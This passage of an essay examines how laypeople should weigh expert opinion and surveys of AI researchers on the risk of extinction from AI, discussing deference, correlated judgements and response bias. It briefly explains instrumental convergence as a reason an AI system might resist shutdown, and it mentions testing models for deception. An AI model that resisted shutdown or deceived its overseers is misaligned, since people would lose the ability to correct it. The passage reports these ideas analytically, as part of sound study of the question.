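The first bracket measures how much evidence X's opinion provides on its own. The second measures how much Y's opinion adds once the novice knows what X thinks. If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees with X whether or not X is right, so both probabilities in the second bracket are one and Y's opinion adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y agrees with X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

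Y's agreement supports X's view only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Suppose Y would agree 80 per cent of the time if X is right and 50 per cent of the time if X is wrong. The second bracket is then 1.6, the combined ratio for the two experts is 4.8, and the layperson's probability rises from 1 per cent to about 4.6 per cent. Y could meet this condition by reaching the same view separately, or by hearing X's reasons, looking hard for flaws and finding none. A researcher who read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* intending to refute it and came away worried therefore adds evidence, even though the idea came from Bostrom.

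A formula for averages gives a rough idea of what this means for a long list of names. If *n* people each make an estimate, and any two of them have errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

A correlation of zero means that the errors are unrelated, so they tend to cancel out. A correlation of one means that everybody makes the same error, so averaging does not help. With a correlation of 0.3, the 350 signatories of the 2023 statement would count as about 3.3 independent opinions. Adding names would barely help, because at that correlation even a million people would count as less than 3.34. If the correlation were 0.05, however, the 350 would count as about 19.

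The number of signatures therefore matters much less than the correlation between the experts' judgements, which nobody knows. AI researchers read many of the same papers, attend the same conferences and move between the same few companies, which suggests that the correlation is well above zero. The formula also leaves out the people who did not sign. If the organisers had asked 400 experts, 350 signatures would be striking, but if they had asked 40,000, the refusals would be more informative than the signatures.

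### Does agreement have to be independent?

Many philosophers think it obvious that another person's opinion should move you only to the extent that it is independent of the opinions you have already counted. Jennifer Lackey has challenged this because it is hard to say what kind of dependence would make agreement worthless. Experts share data, teachers and instruments, and Hardwig's 99 physicists could not have done their experiment otherwise. Someone who relies on a colleague's word may still have checked that the colleague is reliable, and may stay alert for evidence against the claim. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence and thinks such a person's agreement still counts. On her view, the problem with followers who would believe anything they heard is their poor judgement rather than their dependence on others.

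Goldman has a good reply about the followers. If a guru is right nine times out of ten, followers who copy everything he believes are equally accurate, but their agreement gives a novice no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Lackey is more persuasive about ordinary researchers, who rarely copy anyone so completely.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, because people choose whom to follow. Suppose hundreds of capable researchers could have taken their view of extinction from either Hinton or LeCun, and most chose Hinton. If they are any good at choosing, their choice is evidence, even though none of them has examined the risk directly. Goldman's formula can account for this, because such followers are more likely to side with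 Hinton when he is right than when he is wrong, but a novice can't learn from it how well they choose.

Barnett (2019), in *Belief dependence*, suggests asking whether you should have expected the experts to agree before you heard from them. If you could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is worth no more than one person's belief alone. This test is convenient for novices, who may know roughly what someone was likely to say without knowing how they reached that view. Anyone could have predicted that the staff of the Center for AI Safety would endorse the centre's own statement, so their signatures add almost nothing. It would have been harder to predict that the head of a company building AI systems would sign a statement comparing the risk from those systems with nuclear war.

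None of this shows how much harm partial dependence does. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* says that philosophers on both sides have argued about this without estimates, and it uses jury theorems, mathematical results about voting, to address the question. If eleven people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time. A real group of experts will usually fall in between, though a group misled by a shared mistake can do worse than its members would alone.

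Language models provide a clear case of dependence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) used a question from a survey of AI researchers to ask 241 language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The models' median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question had a median of 5 per cent, but the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

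The 241 models agree with one another far more than the humans do, but they come from only 33 developers, who train them on large amounts of human writing, probably including the published polls. When the models explained their answers, 18 per cent of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that these answers "are not independent judgments". Chatbots that agree with a poll of researchers may only be repeating it, so a person who reads the poll and then asks three chatbots may not have four independent sources.

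The models' answers may not be mere repetition, since more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7 per cent at the lowest prices to about 13 per cent at the highest. Kauk leaves open whether this reflects any understanding of what AI can do. He also found that newer models agree more closely than older ones, but this may be because they share more of their training data, rather than because they are converging on the truth as experts might.

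### When the argument replaces the expert

Some people think an expert's opinion stops mattering once you have heard the expert's reasons. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is the standard defence of this idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligence could destroy humanity, imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who hears only the claims should believe the geologist far more readily. But suppose each then gives a full technical case, equally good and with references that check out. If the listener can follow both cases, the geologist's fame should now make very little difference.

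The general idea is screening off, when knowing one thing makes another irrelevant as evidence. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90 per cent of the time it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9 per cent. If you know that the sprinkler is running, the chance is 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. He thinks experts and arguments are related in a similar way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and these arguments persuade the experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and someone who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign:

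P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

The list of signatories is therefore nearly useless to a specialist who knows the case for extinction risk thoroughly, which is also why so many people who work on AI risk find appeals to expert concern irritating.

The equation holds only for a listener who can judge the argument. To a listener who can't, as Yudkowsky says, the expert is "simply uttering mystical syllables", and whether to believe them depends a great deal on who is speaking. Novices are in this position, but they may not notice it when the argument is in plain language. A novice may be able to repeat all four of Linch's steps without knowing how strong the third one is. Hinton's and LeCun's opinions of that step are still informative, because they are better equipped to judge it. A novice who feels persuaded or unpersuaded and disregards the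 experts' opinions has wrongly assumed that hearing an argument is enough to be able to assess it.

Even a capable listener seldom hears the whole argument. The economist Robin Hanson commented under Yudkowsky's essay that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought that people generally trust authority too much when they can partly evaluate the arguments, and would do better to rely on argument wherever they can. He conceded in the essay that a good authority is more likely to know about any opposing evidence, and that a listener cannot check for such evidence by studying what the authority mentions. In the comments he made an exception for global warming, writing that so many observations bear on it that a person who tries to check them is even more doomed than one who tries to decide which authority to trust.

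The direct argument for extinction risk from AI is fairly short, and laypeople can test parts of it, such as whether things going "very badly" has to mean extinction. Other parts depend on technical facts that they have to take from someone else. It makes sense for them to judge the parts they can assess and defer to experts on the rest, but they can only do this if somebody has given them the argument.

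### How much deference, and to whom

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues for far more deference than most people would accept. He holds that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other person equally well placed to judge, and that the views of your peers and superiors should almost entirely determine what you believe. In his simplest case, two equally good judges look at a tree. Adam is 80 per cent sure it is an oak and Beatrice is 40 per cent sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60 per cent, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too, since they know they are equally reliable. He would give experts more weight than peers. He compares the layperson's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock, because once you have read the clock, the sundial adds essentially no information about the time.

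Lewis also asks people who dismiss experts for their mistakes or biases, "How are you better?" Showing that AI researchers forecast badly does not help a sceptic who forecasts just as badly and knows less about AI. This is a strong objection to anyone who rejects the experts and then confidently asserts that the risk is zero, but it does not support the experts' own figure of 5 per cent. Lewis says that if the relevant experts disagree, you should have little confidence in any answer, and that applies to 5 per cent as much as to zero.

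He admits that it can be hard to know which experts to defer to. Someone who asked in the early 1940s whether a vastly more powerful explosive was coming would probably have heard "no" from explosives specialists and "yes" from the physicists of the Manhattan Project. Choosing between them means deciding whether the question is about explosives or physics, which requires some of the thinking about the subject itself that deference was supposed to make unnecessary.

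Deference can also distort the evidence available to others. Suppose Beatrice defers to Adam and announces 60 instead of her own 40. Charlie, who also thinks 40, then averages Adam's 80, Beatrice's 60 and his own 40, and gets 60. He would have got about 53 if Beatrice had announced her own opinion, because Adam's would not have been counted twice. Lewis recommends keeping two figures, one for how things look "by my lights" and another for what you believe all things considered, and usually publishing the first. Hinton has given both kinds of figure, and anyone who averages his lower, more widely quoted one with his colleagues' estimates counts some of their opinions twice. A commenter under Lewis's essay describes unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing a cow's weight one after another, in which more deference made the crowd slower to converge on the right answer.

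People often defer to a famous individual. Ben Garfinkel objected to one case of this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a response to a post in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's death as virtually certain. Garfinkel thought the post contained no significant new arguments, so he took the large reaction to it on the Effective Altruism Forum and elsewhere as a sign that readers were deferring to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments. But Garfinkel listed dramatic predictions from earlier in Yudkowsky's career that he thought had turned out wrong or overconfident, including one that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. He concluded that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers.

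Garfinkel later admitted that he had picked the examples that came to mind and that the essay did not properly support its main thesis. He stood by the claim that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some people may be early because they are too confident. This caution is useful when thinking about AI risk, because the people who know the arguments best include those who invented them.

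Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel answered that this was no longer the main question for his readers, who needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5 per cent or 99. They were partly addressing different questions. A pioneer can be excellent at identifying dangers that deserve investigation but poor at estimating how probable they are. Ngo's defence therefore supports citing Yudkowsky to argue that the subject deserves attention, but it doesn't justify relying on his probability estimates.

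Lewis and Garfinkel agree more than their titles suggest. Lewis complains that people in the same community show "fawning obeisance" to a few thought leaders, and he wants them to defer to a broad class of experts. Garfinkel's criticism is consistent with this, because he wants readers to give less weight to Yudkowsky and more to other researchers, and does not ask them to rely on their own judgment instead.

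Philosophers disagree about what laypeople should do with their own reasons when they defer to an expert. Linda Zagzebski argues that when you recognise someone as an authority on a question, their belief should replace your reasons, not just be added to them. Suppose a doctor is right 90 per cent of the time and a patient 60 per cent. A patient who overrules the doctor whenever they disagree will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Other philosophers think you should weigh an expert's word along with everything else you know. If the doctor and patient judge independently, and each answer was equally likely to begin with, the patient's disagreement lowers the chance that the doctor is right from 90 per cent to about 86. The patient should still do what the doctor says, so the two views lead to the same decision in this case.

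Whether novices replace their own judgment with an expert's or weigh the two together matters more when the expert is only slightly better than they are. If the expert is right 65 per cent of the time, a novice who defers completely will be 65 per cent confident in the expert's answer, while one who weighs it against their own reasons will be about 55 per cent confident. On extinction, nobody has shown how much better the experts are, so a novice has little basis for setting their own reasons aside completely.

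Lackey's further objection to replacement is that someone who has given up their own reasons can't tell when an authority says something outrageous. She would have us treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence for us to weigh and who can help us understand the question. We can ask an adviser to explain, so a novice who treats Hinton as one should also want to hear why he signed, whereas his signature alone might be enough for a novice who treats him as an authority in Zagzebski's sense.

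## Who counts as an expert, and what surveys of AI researchers find

A layperson who wants expert advice on the risk of extinction from AI has to choose which experts to ask. AI has never caused an extinction, so no profession has direct experience of the subject, but several professions each know part of it.

Pollsters usually go to machine-learning researchers first. These researchers know how developers train AI systems, which methods are improving and where they fail. But their work seldom requires them to think about how a system might overpower an army or why a government might fail to stop it, and few have specifically studied the danger.

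AI safety researchers have studied the risk of extinction from AI, some of them for decades. They know the arguments and the usual objections, and they test models for deception and resistance to shutdown. However, people tend to enter this field because they are already worried, so a safety researcher's high estimate may reflect what they believed when they joined more than anything they have learned since. Selection probably also affects the people who build AI, but in the opposite direction, because anyone convinced that the technology will kill everybody has a good reason to find other work.

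Staff at the leading laboratories see models before the public does. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews, held in August and September 2025, with 25 leading researchers from these laboratories and from universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about whether it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities, and the academics were more sceptical than the laboratory staff. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of their best coding and research systems for internal use. If they are right, academics will increasingly be judging systems they cannot examine. But laboratory staff may have money at stake, and an outsider can't tell whether they expect explosive growth because of what they have seen or took the job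 because they already expected it.

Forecasters are used to estimating probabilities, but they may know little about AI, and their track records come from questions that resolve within a few years. Social scientists know something about how companies and governments behave when a profitable technology turns out to be dangerous, but they have to rely on others to tell them what the technology can do. Security specialists know what it takes to make a pathogen or break into a power grid, which helps in assessing catastrophes that involve a known weapon, but helps much less in assessing whether an AI system could take control in a way nobody has thought of.

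Assessing Linch's four-step argument requires several kinds of expertise. A machine-learning researcher is probably the best person to ask whether developers can specify what goals a system will have. Whether things going "very badly" means extinction depends on biology, military power and politics. A machine-learning researcher who gives a single probability of extinction is therefore combining a judgement inside their field with several outside it.

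Estimates also depend on which group is asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, who have measured records of accuracy on short-range questions, to 4.75 per cent among general specialists in existential risk.

### Hinton and Bengio against LeCun

Most appeals to expert concern name individuals, which avoids having to decide who counts as an expert. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from eleven well-known people, including Bengio (20 per cent), Hinton (10 to 20 per cent) and LeCun (below 0.01 per cent). Hinton's estimate is at least a thousand times higher than LeCun's.

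Someone who cites Hinton and Bengio can say that two of the three men who shared a Turing Award are worried. But three people is a very small sample, and the majority would have gone the other way if one of the two had changed his mind. A sceptic can also choose a different panel. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), a feature republished by an Australian research centre, three of the five experts who answered that question said no.

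Longer lists are not much better if the compiler chooses whom to include. Ten of the eleven people in *The AI Risk Spectrum* put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and LeCun is the only sceptic. The highest figures come from people known mainly for their work on AI risk, including Yampolskiy at 99.9 per cent, Yudkowsky above 95 and Hendrycks above 80. The eleven were also not all estimating the same thing.

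In the largest of Grace's surveys, described below, about 1,030 researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and about 1,140 gave it less than 5 per cent. A campaigner and a sceptic could each compile an accurate list of a thousand researchers whose answers support their side.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

A survey can avoid this problem by choosing whom to ask before anyone knows their views. Grace's ESPAI does this by writing to people who have published at leading AI venues. The latest wave is from 2024, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the replies in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls the 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents.

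Most of the extinction figures in circulation come from the 2023 wave, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone who had recently published at one of five conferences or in one journal and whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 researchers in all. About 15 per cent took part.

Nearly all of them answered two questions about catastrophe. For one, they had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the other, they estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of this second question, chosen at random.

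| Question in the 2023 wave | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, once machines outdo humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, because humans cannot control future AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

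Extinction through losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median in the third row is twice as high, at 10 per cent rather than 5. This is partly because people answer in round numbers. The share giving at least 10 per cent was 47 per cent for the general question and 51 per cent for the one about losing control, and that small difference was enough to move the median from 5 to 10. Reporting that researchers are twice as worried about losing control would greatly exaggerate the difference.

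The mean is also much higher than the median, because a minority of very high answers pulls it up. For the version in the second row, the mean was 16.2 per cent, a figure repeated in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard. Both numbers are correct, but "the average researcher says 16 per cent" is misleading about what a typical researcher thinks.

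These figures are not strictly probabilities of extinction, because the questions also cover permanent disempowerment. Grace wanted to include any outcome that was effectively the end of humanity. In the AI Impacts FAQ of October 2025, she lists this among the survey's weaknesses and says there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of what respondents had in mind. Some of them wrote in to mention other disasters, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. Shortening the result to "a 5 per cent risk of extinction" therefore probably overstates it.

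Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, though nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Eighty-six per cent said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserves substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong ranked about halfway down the list.

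Campaigners seldom quote the survey question that asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the respondents, 11 per cent said almost entirely and 44 per cent said to a large extent. More than half therefore attributed the concerns largely to misunderstandings, even though the median respondent saw a 5 per cent chance of something like extinction. The two views are compatible, because a researcher can think that the public fears the wrong things and still think there is something to fear. But a person who defers to these researchers on the 5 per cent should also take their opinion of public concerns into account.

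The researchers surveyed were also divided about what to do. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Stuart Russell has argued that an advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and a majority called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they generally did not think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems. Thirty-five per cent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, while 39 per cent said faster progress would.

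Researchers' views on the speed of AI development may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Part of the difference could come from a different set of respondents and from the wording, since someone can prefer a slower pace without supporting a policy to bring it about.

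### Did experts once agree that there was no risk?

Grace first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. The 352 who took part gave a median probability of 5 per cent to an extremely bad outcome, the same as in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers therefore had no consensus in 2016 that the risk was zero, although Etzioni's headline that year, that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat, gives the impression that they were calm then and have since changed their minds.

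Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, because nobody knew how many experts were concerned about superintelligence and how many ignored the subject or thought it science fiction.

The 2016 result also counts against the claim that experts have become steadily more alarmed about extinction. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outdoing humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Even though researchers expected such machines much sooner, their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

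The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2022, and the share who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023. Researchers seem to have become less hopeful and more interested in safety without changing their estimate of the worst case.

The 5 per cent figure may be less stable than it looks. In 2019 another team put a similar five-outcome question to researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and 524 of the 2,652 they contacted took part. The median for "extremely bad" was 2 per cent. Grace and colleagues report this result alongside their own and describe the two as broadly in line. That is fair if the claim is that researchers do not treat the risk as negligible, but less reassuring for someone who wants to use the number itself, because 5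 per cent is two and a half times 2 per cent.

### The people who did not reply

Most criticism of Grace's 2023 survey is about the approximately 17,000 researchers who were contacted but did not take part. If they were less worried than the people who replied, the published figures are too high.

Grace first defends the 15 per cent response rate as normal. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26 per cent, but an expected rate of only about 10 per cent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. She also compares ESPAI with a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had about 50 per cent more respondents but a response rate of 4 per cent. Grace could not reconstruct how O'Donovan's team chose whom to invite, and the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

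ESPAI looks like the better of the two surveys. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be heavily biased, and a smaller bias would be enough to move the median. In 2023, 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only about half of the researchers invited, and any larger difference in response rates would put the true median below 5 per cent.

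In the forum thread *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a bigger response bias. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, he reasoned, the share who put at least a 10 per cent chance on an outcome like extinction might be 20 per cent rather than the reported 40, which he called a significant revision. Given the survey's overall response rate of 15 per cent, about a third of the worried researchers would have replied, compared with about one in nine of the others.

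Something would have to cause a gap that wide, and Grace tried to remove the obvious causes. Her invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. She paid respondents, typically $50 each, so that people with no particular interest would have a reason to take part. People could still leave once they saw the questions, but only about 15 per cent of those who looked at them left without answering any, and extinction did not come up until the third page. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question was less worried than everyone who answered it, the medians would still be 5 per cent.

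She concedes that AI safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3 per cent of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which she treats as a rough upper limit on the share who were safety researchers. Even if all of these people put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more, excluding them would still leave about 53 per cent of the other respondents giving such an answer.

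Some researchers, including the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, decline to take the survey because they dislike it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a related complaint from critics of the effective altruism movement, who say its preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from the harm AI already does through discrimination and the loss of privacy. People who agree may well decline to take part because they don't want to generate more headlines about extinction, and their absence would make the results too pessimistic.

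Grace has little evidence about how many such people there are. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve out of tens of thousands did, and two mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. She thinks objectors could conceivably be 10 per cent of non-respondents but are probably fewer. If they were 10 per cent and all of them put the risk below 5 per cent, the share putting it at 5 per cent or more would again fall from 58 per cent to about 53. The share drops slightly below half only if this is combined with the worst case for the safety enthusiasts.

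The remaining suspicion is about the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work to reduce AI risk. Grace answers that funding for this kind of research has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias while secretly introducing it. This is a good reply to an accusation of rigging the results, but it doesn't address the milder worry that funders influence which surveys exist. A foundation concerned about surveillance might have paid for four waves of detailed questions on surveillance, and the headline figures would have been about that instead.

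Even allowing for non-response, the researchers who reported a substantial risk are far too numerous to be a few cranks. If everyone who didn't reply thinks the risk is zero, which is an absurd assumption, the 58 per cent of respondents who put it at 5 per cent or more still come to nearly 1,600 people, or about 8 per cent of everyone Grace contacted.

### How much thought is behind the 5 per cent?

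Grace's strongest check looks at the respondents least likely to have taken part out of concern. She picked those who said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The survey's example for "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this", and for "a little" it was that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. This group's median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents.

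This is good evidence that the result is not due to worried enthusiasts, since someone who has barely thought about a danger is unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey to publicise it. The check is imperfect, because among people who have thought little about the question, those with a vague unease may still be more willing to respond than those who find the subject silly. But Grace's vague invitation gave them little chance to act on that difference.

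The same check gives a reason to doubt that the 5 per cent figure reflects expertise. If researchers who can't remember thinking about the question give the same median as those who have thought about it, the median does not depend much on having studied the question. Hardwig argued for deferring to experts because they have investigated the matter and the layperson has not. A machine-learning researcher who has never considered how AI might cause extinction has not investigated this matter either.

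Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on researchers' answers. This is evidence against the idea that years of working with AI systems might give a person a sound feeling for how controllable they are, even without special study of catastrophe, because more experience should then make some difference. People who had thought about the subject a lot gave slightly higher figures. Quite possibly, 5 per cent is simply what a numerate person writes down when they consider something unlikely but won't rule it out.

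Grace uses the survey to refute the claim that nobody in AI is worried, and shallow opinions are enough for that. But a layperson who wants to adopt 5 per cent as their own estimate needs the figure to come from knowledge they lack, and many of the respondents did not base their answers on such knowledge.

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues also suggests that researchers are uncertain. Tech Brew (2025) quotes O'Donovan and colleagues as finding support for the idea that "distance lends enchantment", with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology. They contrast these researchers with the company leaders and self-proclaimed experts who dominate public debate. The survey's response rate was 4 per cent, so its result should be treated with caution. But Grace's respondents also disagreed widely, and in 2023 nearly two thirds of them gave some probability to both an extremely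 good and an extremely bad future.

### Does knowing the arguments make experts worry?

If most AI researchers have thought little about extinction, it would help to know what the better-informed ones believe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics, and asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their main goal is. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

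This gap is surprising because instrumental convergence is central to the usual argument for extinction risk. It explains why a system might resist shutdown even though nobody built it to. Researchers who reject the argument without knowing this idea may be rejecting a version they know from films.

Field found that his respondents' opinions clustered into two outlooks. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Given this disagreement about what AI is, it is unsurprising that the two groups' probability estimates differ so much.

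People who knew more of the safety ideas leaned towards the second outlook. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. If so, learning about the research raises concern, and the low estimates of researchers who don't know it deserve less weight. But the causation could easily run the other way. People who are already anxious about AI are more likely to read about instrumental convergence than people who think the danger absurd, much as people who fear flying may know more about air accidents than other passengers. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations.

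The sample also makes it harder to tell whether knowing AI safety concepts changes people's views of the risks. Roughly one in ten of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship that also supported his study. They know the vocabulary from their work, and they were much less likely than the others to call the risks overstated. In a small sample, a handful of such people can produce a correlation even if knowledge makes no difference to anyone else. The correlations are also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

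Field also ran one experiment. He gave each participant a short reading, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a neutral news article, and asked for their opinions before and after. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. If knowledge strongly raised concern, the effect might have been clearer, but a reading of under five minutes provides very little knowledge, and only 87 people got that far.

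The most worried participants, for their part, were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. So a novice deciding whom to trust is partly choosing between people who know more about today's systems and people who know more about the case for fearing later ones. Even so, 77 per cent of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who also thought that people exaggerate those risks.

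### Asking specialists in AI harm

Another approach is to survey people who study the dangers of AI instead of AI researchers in general. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, including policy advisers, governance specialists and technical researchers. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the survey mostly avoided the question of whether machine-learning researchers can judge politics or biosecurity.

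The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

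These numbers measure much milder outcomes than ESPAI's, though they sound far more alarming. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A wave of cybercrime could do that much financial damage without killing anybody. A campaigner who cites this study as evidence that experts see a 20 per cent chance of extinction by 2030 has misread it.

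Some panel members nominated themselves through a public form, and others were recommended by colleagues. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more concerned than experts in general, and that asking them only about their own specialities may increase this difference. For example, someone who has spent years working on AI-enabled fraud probably knows more about it than anyone else on the panel, but is probably also among the people most inclined to think it serious.

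Even assuming sensible precautions, the panel gave each of the 24 risks an average chance of catastrophe of at least 5 per cent. All of the risks may be that dangerous, but the method could also have inflated the figures. A few very high answers can raise an average, and participants had to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, including "catastrophic". They may have been reluctant to give any level almost no points.

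The Delphi rounds let participants correct misunderstandings and learn from specialists in other fields, which should have improved their answers. But by November each participant had seen the others' ratings twice, so the 272 final answers were no longer independent. Grace's respondents answered without seeing one another's replies, but many had hardly considered the question.

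## Whether expertise in AI brings skill at forecasting extinction

A researcher who tries a new way of training a language model usually finds out within days or weeks whether it worked. After some years of this, she may be able to tell from a colleague's plan that it will fail. She also knows something relevant to extinction risk, such as how hard it is to make a model behave, but her work gives her no similar practice at predicting how the finished model will affect the world. Those effects depend on who buys it, what they use it for, how rivals and governments respond, and whether anyone notices a problem in time to fix it.

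The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied fire commanders who make good decisions under pressure without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found to their surprise that they mostly agreed about when to trust an expert's hunches. Hunches are reliable only if the field has regular patterns linking signs to outcomes and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions, and some detect a dangerous infection before a blood test shows it. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition because the outcomes are effectively unpredictable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts made such forecasts no better than untrained newspaper readers.

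Forecasts of extinction from AI meet neither condition. There are no past cases to show which signs come before such an event, and the feedback is almost useless. If one researcher in 2016 put the risk this century at 5 per cent and another put it at 0.5 per cent, both would have expected the ten years without an extinction that followed, so those years do little to show whose forecast was better. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

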